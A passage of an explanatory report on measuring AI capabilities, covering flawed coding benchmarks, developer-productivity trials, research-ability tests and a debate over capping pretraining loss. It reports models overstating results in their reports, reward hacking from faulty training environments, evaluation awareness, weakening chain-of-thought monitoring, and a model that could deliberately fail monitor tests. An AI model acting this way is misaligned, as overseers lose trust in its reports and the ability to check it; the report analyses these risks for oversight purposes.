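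Test scores and merge rates also improved at different times. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed but had poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality.

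METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable changes. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier to pass. METR also found weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR included only the best model at each date.

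### The end of SWE-bench Verified

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one where an acceptable change had failed. A larger audit by OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, suggests that acceptable changes fail the tests more often on the hardest problems.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly of two kinds:

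- Some tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one problem, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- Others tested for extra work. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

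Models could still gain points by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all seen some of the problems or solutions in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

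OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and notes that it mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects, so even a perfect version would cover only a small part of software engineering.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, a model could score at most about 70% by solving only sound tasks, so at least about 10 points of the top score came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution.

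### A stricter test of code quality

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for meeting further criteria.

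Some of these criteria go beyond ordinary tests. The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't detect the fault. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks, with 43% more criteria that a solution must meet to avoid a score of zero. Its instructions leave more for the agent to work out. For example, if a bug appears in two places and the user mentions only one, the agent should fix both.

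| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. Stricter grading can widen a gap this way because one missed requirement makes the whole result fail, just as one wrong step does in a long task. Suppose one model meets each requirement 95% of the time and another 90%, independently. With 10 requirements, they succeed on 60% and 35% of tasks. With 14 requirements, the first model's success rate falls by less than a fifth, to 49%, while the second's falls by a third, to 23%. The tasks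 changed too, so the extra requirements probably explain only part of the wider gap.

A score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. If 60% of its solutions avoided a zero, and those solutions earned an average of 80% of the points, the score would be 48%. The grading standard may also be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution that Cognition uses differs from the change the project merged.

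According to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro but 29.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode. The tasks and scoring rules differ so much that the 51-point gap doesn't measure any single weakness. But it shows that a buyer can learn little from "80% on a coding benchmark" without knowing what the benchmark requires.

FrontierCode has its own weaknesses. Cognition, the company behind it, sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in the results. Outsiders can't easily check the tasks, because Cognition keeps them private to stop them leaking into training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels version 1.1 "Not enough info".

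### Whether AI saves developers time

AI may save developers time even when its changes need repairs, and it may slow them down if checking a sound change takes too long. In early 2025, METR measured AI's effect on working time directly in a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI.

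The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. People can therefore be wrong about whether a tool is helping them, even right after using it.

METR thinks its review studies make the slowdown less surprising, because models could write the core of a solution but left a lot of other work undone. The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models at the time, had a time horizon of about an hour, a small fraction of what public models reach now.

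METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took about 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

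A trial can miss a large benefit if developers don't submit the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the total time, but if the developer submits only the five tasks it doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low and decided to change how it runs these experiments.

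Counting merged changes doesn't require people to work without AI, but the gain in useful work can be much smaller than the gain in code, because people also start writing code that wasn't worth the effort before. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

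### Two tests of research that seem to disagree

Two studies from October 2026 give very different impressions of how good AI is at research.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

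In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, so it would get about as far with 100 hours of experiments as the best expert attempt would with 230.

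The studies are compatible because they test different parts of research. A model can be good at choosing the next experiment to answer a given question and still fail to think of a new method. In Epoch AI's test, the model had to find the idea, make it work and judge whether it was any good, so a weakness in any step could ruin the result. *TasteVal* isolates how well a model chooses and interprets experiments. Another agent does the programming, so a weakness there matters less.

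The human standards also differ. Epoch AI compared the models with a method that had already succeeded, and researchers elsewhere had probably tried many ideas that failed. The experts in *TasteVal* had to work on problems someone else had chosen. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Fable 5, and the best efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A third test gave the models even more help. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley took the code from 48 published computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. Agents had five hours to write a better replacement, without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original in 28 cases. This is impressive engineering, but the original researchers had already chosen a worthwhile problem, built the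 surrounding program and decided how to measure success. Some of the papers may also have been in the models' training data.

An organisation that wants to use AI for research should therefore consider which parts of the work it plans to hand over. The *TasteVal* result supports letting a model plan experiments on a well-defined question. Epoch AI's result is a reason not to put a model in charge of a whole project, especially if nobody will check its report.

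### Achievements that no score had predicted

Benchmarks can also make people expect too little. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science about how fast certain problems can be solved. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. In July, the programmer Jarred Sumner described using Claude to move Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising Claude.

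Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists further examples from pre-release tests. The model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, into a form that a computer can check. The Decoder reports that the payment company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code. The model finished in a day, and Stripe estimates that a full team would have needed more than two months.

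Nobody could have predicted from a benchmark score that a model would do any of these particular things. Most benchmarks use problems whose answers their designers already know, so they can't include a theorem that nobody has proved. Designers also keep tasks short enough to run many times on many models. A company with an important problem can use far more computing power, let the model try for days and have experts work with the model.

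Solving a real problem is strong evidence of capability because nobody has to argue about whether a benchmark resembles the work. But a success doesn't show how often the model succeeds. If a model can solve one in 1,000 open problems and people give it 5,000, they can expect to announce about five solutions, and the other 4,995 attempts will probably go unreported. Some results also depend on help from experts, so they may show what a model and a specialist can do together.

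Counting discoveries over time is more informative than collecting examples because it makes it easier to tell a general increase from a few famous cases, though the counts still leave out failed attempts. In an August 2026 note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had increased the rate.

Many of the achievements so far also come from work that is much easier to check than to do. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a programmer can run a rewritten program and the original on the same inputs and compare the results. The model can therefore fail many times without doing much harm. Much office work can't be checked this way, and a manager may need almost as long to find the mistakes in a report as to write it. This probably helps explain why Claude Fable 5.2 can solve open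 problems in physics but fell short in Hong's tests on Epoch's own work.

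## Choosing a measure for forecasts and limits

A company about to start an expensive training run wants to predict how good the model will be. Governments and companies that want to slow AI development need to choose a level at which it has to stop. Both have to rely on a measure before they know everything the finished system can do. Loss is a good measure for some forecasts, but specialists disagree about whether it should also be used to set limits.

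### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes the best-known forecast of this kind. The company trained a series of smaller models with the same methods, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It measured their loss on its own codebase and fitted a curve:

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

$C$ is the training compute, $c$ is the irreducible loss, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Soon after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict its final loss very accurately.

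OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It assumed that the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, improves with compute in a regular way:

$$-\,\text{mean of }\ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Suppose the left-hand side is 2.0 for a small model, which means a typical pass rate of about 14%, and falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. For a model with 1,000 times more compute, the left-hand side would be 1.02, which means a typical pass rate of 36%.

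OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. Most of the predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only if smaller models solve the problems at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm.

A trend can also reverse. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the tests in the technical report, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted a decline.

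### Abilities that nobody forecast

OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's response that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the curve's vertical axis.

This is a little too strong if taken literally. Within one series of models, more compute brings lower loss, so OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores was in effect a forecast of an ability at a particular loss. Other researchers have predicted benchmark scores without using loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods, testing each by using older models to predict the scores of newer ones. Some methods predict a score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predict a general measure, such as a rating based on people's votes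 between pairs of answers, and then convert it into a score.

In February 2025, researchers forecast that the best agents would solve about 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by the start of 2026. The best score by then was 80.9%. This six-point miss is small for a forecast made almost a year ahead, especially since OpenAI's later audit implied that a model could reach only about 84% without solving faulty problems.

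All these forecasts were for tests that already existed and that weaker models sometimes passed. Solving open mathematical problems, which OpenAI's models began to do at a loss of about 0.76, met neither condition. Every model scores zero until one solves an open problem, so the earlier scores can't be used to predict whether or when that will happen. Yudkowsky's remark therefore holds for the abilities that people most want to predict.

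In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, a speaker similarly says that researchers can predict the test loss, but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

Even when researchers know how a score depends on loss, a small error in the predicted loss can make the forecast score badly wrong. For a task with 100 independent steps, a predicted loss of 0.025 per step gives a success rate of 8%. If the actual loss is 0.035 per step, the success rate is 3%.

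### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He agrees with Yudkowsky on that point and treats it as a reason for caution. He proposes that AI developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit to not passing the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set the next limit.

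Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He expects this monitoring to become less reliable as models improve, and expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them.

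Several OpenAI employees soon explained that this was not yet a specific proposal. It leaves open exactly where the first limit should be and who would enforce it.

机器之心 lists four reasons for basing the limits on loss. Loss reflects a wide range of abilities in a single number, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models may pick up risky behaviour. It may also give early warning of abilities that no test covers.

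MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, shows how a benchmark saturates. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

Saturation is a serious problem for safety because companies rely partly on their models failing tests. If a model can't do a simplified version of a dangerous task, its developer can argue that it can't do the real task either. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that the largest companies justify releasing their models partly by such upper bounds on risk. Once a model passes every available test, the results no longer provide an upper bound.

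The last of the four reasons sets loss apart from the limits that companies already use. According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks name intolerable capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to build biological weapons. Evaluators might test for this by asking novices to work through a simulated version of the task, some with the model's help and some without. Such a test measures a specific danger directly, but somebody has to think of the danger first. Loss can fall because of a skill that nobody thought to test, but the fall doesn't identify the skill, so developers wouldn't know which safeguards to prepare.

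### The gains that a loss cap would miss

Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The simplest is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit set between their two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

The capability scores in this example come from Anthropic's private index, but the public index shows the same pattern. In the data from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 147, and their margins of error don't overlap. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not the upper bound that someone would need to cap them.

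A loss cap could still slow progress. Ivanov estimated that open models improve about half as fast when the perplexity of their base models stays constant. If this also held for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the pace. Ivanov notes that this would be better than nothing, and might even be the right amount of slowing. But the estimate comes from a period without a cap. Under a cap, companies would probably move people and computing power from pretraining to post-training, which could speed up the progress that the cap doesn't limit.

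Post-training might make the cap irrelevant. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. Those models could then find ways to build more capable systems without lowering the loss.

### How cheaply a developer can raise the loss

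A company under a cap would benefit from making its loss look worse than it should. Kaplan thinks loss is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because customers don't pay for low loss and distorting it would cost almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and he thinks an auditor could catch that lie more easily than a distorted loss.

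Suppose a developer changes a model so that 5% of its probability always goes to random tokens. The correct token then gets about 95% of its former probability, which adds about 0.05 to the loss, so a loss of 0.70 becomes about 0.75. The most probable token almost always stays the same, so a user who always took that token would notice little difference.

An auditor would probably find that trick quickly. Kaplan's examples are harder to judge because a company could choose them for good reasons. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or replace next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps. It could also leave the test text in a different format from its training text. Kaplan thinks any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the system after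 reinforcement learning.

The weight-decay experiments by Han and colleagues support this, since the models that did best after fine-tuning often had a slightly higher loss. A company could choose a model with higher loss without intending to cheat.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, then train the model a little further to recover any ability the company has hidden. They expect people to notice egregious cheating, but accept that it may be unclear what counts as cheating when a company changes its tokenizer or training objective. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) describes pretraining loss as harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though easy to manipulate if a company is willing to sabotage its results on a known text. Davidmanheim and Kaplan could both be right, because Kaplan's point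 is about how little a company would give up by sabotaging its results.

Developers would also need a common unit. Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any limit on loss per token. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of the proposal, and OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it wasn't hard. Measuring loss in bits per byte would solve most of the problem if everyone used the same test text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare that text.

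### More reinforcement learning or better base models

Kaplan also objects that a cap could make AI systems more dangerous. If companies couldn't improve their base models, they would probably take smaller, cheaper ones and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might even add next-token prediction to the reinforcement learning stage, which a pretraining cap wouldn't cover.

He expects this to go badly because reinforcement learning depends on every reward being right. Anthropic uses thousands of environments, and heavy training can turn a mistake in one of them into a habit of chasing scores. Faulty environments contributed to some of the alignment failures the company recently reported. Pretraining has a much simpler objective. In Anthropic's experience, more capable base models also generalise better from the training that teaches them how to behave.

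Kaplan supports this with results from an automated audit of four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model of the four, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

He calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, which may explain why it behaved well. The audit doesn't test the objection directly, because it compares base models of different strength, whereas a cap would lead companies to give a weaker base model much more reinforcement learning. A direct test would need two equally capable systems, one with a stronger base model and one with more reinforcement learning. The experiment in which later versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader is better evidence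 about the effect of more reinforcement learning, though it covered only one training run.

Better base models may also be harder to monitor, which is the danger Pachocki had in mind. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower base perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning would miss more of what they are doing. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts this trend. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, and on balance he thinks a cap on pretraining alone is the greater risk.

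Nobody has measured these two dangers on the same scale. A stronger base model may behave better but also be harder to check. How much that matters depends on whether the good behaviour in the audit is real, which monitoring is supposed to establish.

### Whether an imperfect cap is worth having

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, accepts that loss misses "at least half the picture" and varies with the tokenizer and the data, but finds it highly useful. Because all metrics have faults, Mowshowitz would reject one for its faults only if something better were available. Mowshowitz also thinks companies can start by publishing figures that outsiders can't compare across companies, because the trend across a single company's models is informative by itself.

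Larsen and colleagues also support a cap, though they prefer other ways of slowing down AI development. They worry less than Kaplan about what a cap leaves out, because developers could add more limits later. Yudkowsky's point also matters less to them. They think development should slow down now, so they would set the cap at the current loss and wouldn't need to know which abilities appear at lower losses.

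Larsen and colleagues worry most about overhang, meaning progress that researchers make during the cap but can't yet use. If a cap held for a year while research at OpenAI continued at its 2026 pace, the first model after the cap could have a loss about 0.156 lower than the last model before it. Competitors could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still think the delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They would support the cap more strongly if it also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

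Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. Because algorithms would keep improving, he would limit computing power or delay the use of new models instead of capping what companies can train.

### Four measures compared

The table compares loss with three other measures that a forecaster or regulator could use.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | When it is available | Cost of distorting it |
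|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts text, including skills that nobody tests | Reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning; which skills improved | During pretraining | Very low |
| Training compute, such as a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations | The size of a training run | Better algorithms; computing spent on experiments | Before the run starts | Fairly low if the company can move work outside the run; higher if it has to falsify records |
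| Capability index, such as the ECI | The finished system's benchmark scores | Abilities without a benchmark, or beyond the hardest one | After post-training and testing | High for a product on sale; lower for an internal model |
| AI's role in AI research | How far AI is speeding up its own development | Dangers in other fields, such as biology | Throughout development, to people with inside access | Low if the company defines and reports the figures itself |

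Training compute is the only one of the four that a regulator can check before training begins. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier AI, both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that threshold. Kaplan thinks that even a developer that set no limits on its own research could remain at the frontier without exceeding the threshold in any single run. He adds that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but that much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

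Anthropic has been calling for a compute threshold of $10^{25}$ since June 2026. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about two years of progress. A compute threshold therefore has to keep falling to cover the same abilities, whereas a given loss or index score doesn't become easier to reach just because algorithms improve.

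Capability indices are much closer to what people care about, but they are imprecise. GPT-5.2 scores 152 in Epoch AI's data, with a range from 149 to 157. That range equals about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. If a limit were set at 153, the index couldn't show whether GPT-5.2 was over it.

Kaplan's argument that an index is costly to distort is also strongest for products. A company loses sales if it releases a deliberately weakened model, but it would lose little by testing an internal model with poor prompts and few tools, then using the same model at full strength for its own research. Internal models are the most likely to speed up AI development, so a limit based on an index needs evaluators who can choose the test conditions.

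Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are more directly relevant to the danger of AI systems building their successors than any benchmark is, but outsiders can't easily check them. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the question.

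### Combining measures, and lifting a limit

Kaplan's alternative would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures. The first is a capability index for the system after post-training. The second is a direct test of whether models can evade monitoring. The third tracks how much AI is accelerating AI research and how much people remain involved. Evaluators embedded in the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

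He also supports an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company should wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. This delay doesn't depend on a capability score, although somebody still has to decide which models count as frontier.

Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements", so he and Kaplan differ mainly over how much importance to give loss. A rule could stop development at whichever limit a model reaches first. For instance, a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, and an AECI limit of 145 would have stopped o3. Such a rule covers more cases than either limit alone, but it would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o1, which was more capable. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one fears abilities that the AECI doesn't measure.

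None of the four measures in the table can establish when it is safe to continue. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Kaplan's tests of whether models can evade monitoring come closest to Pachocki's milestone. Evaluators could ask a model to hide forbidden actions and count how many the monitor catches. But a model that recognised the test could deliberately hide them badly, which would make the monitor look better than it is.
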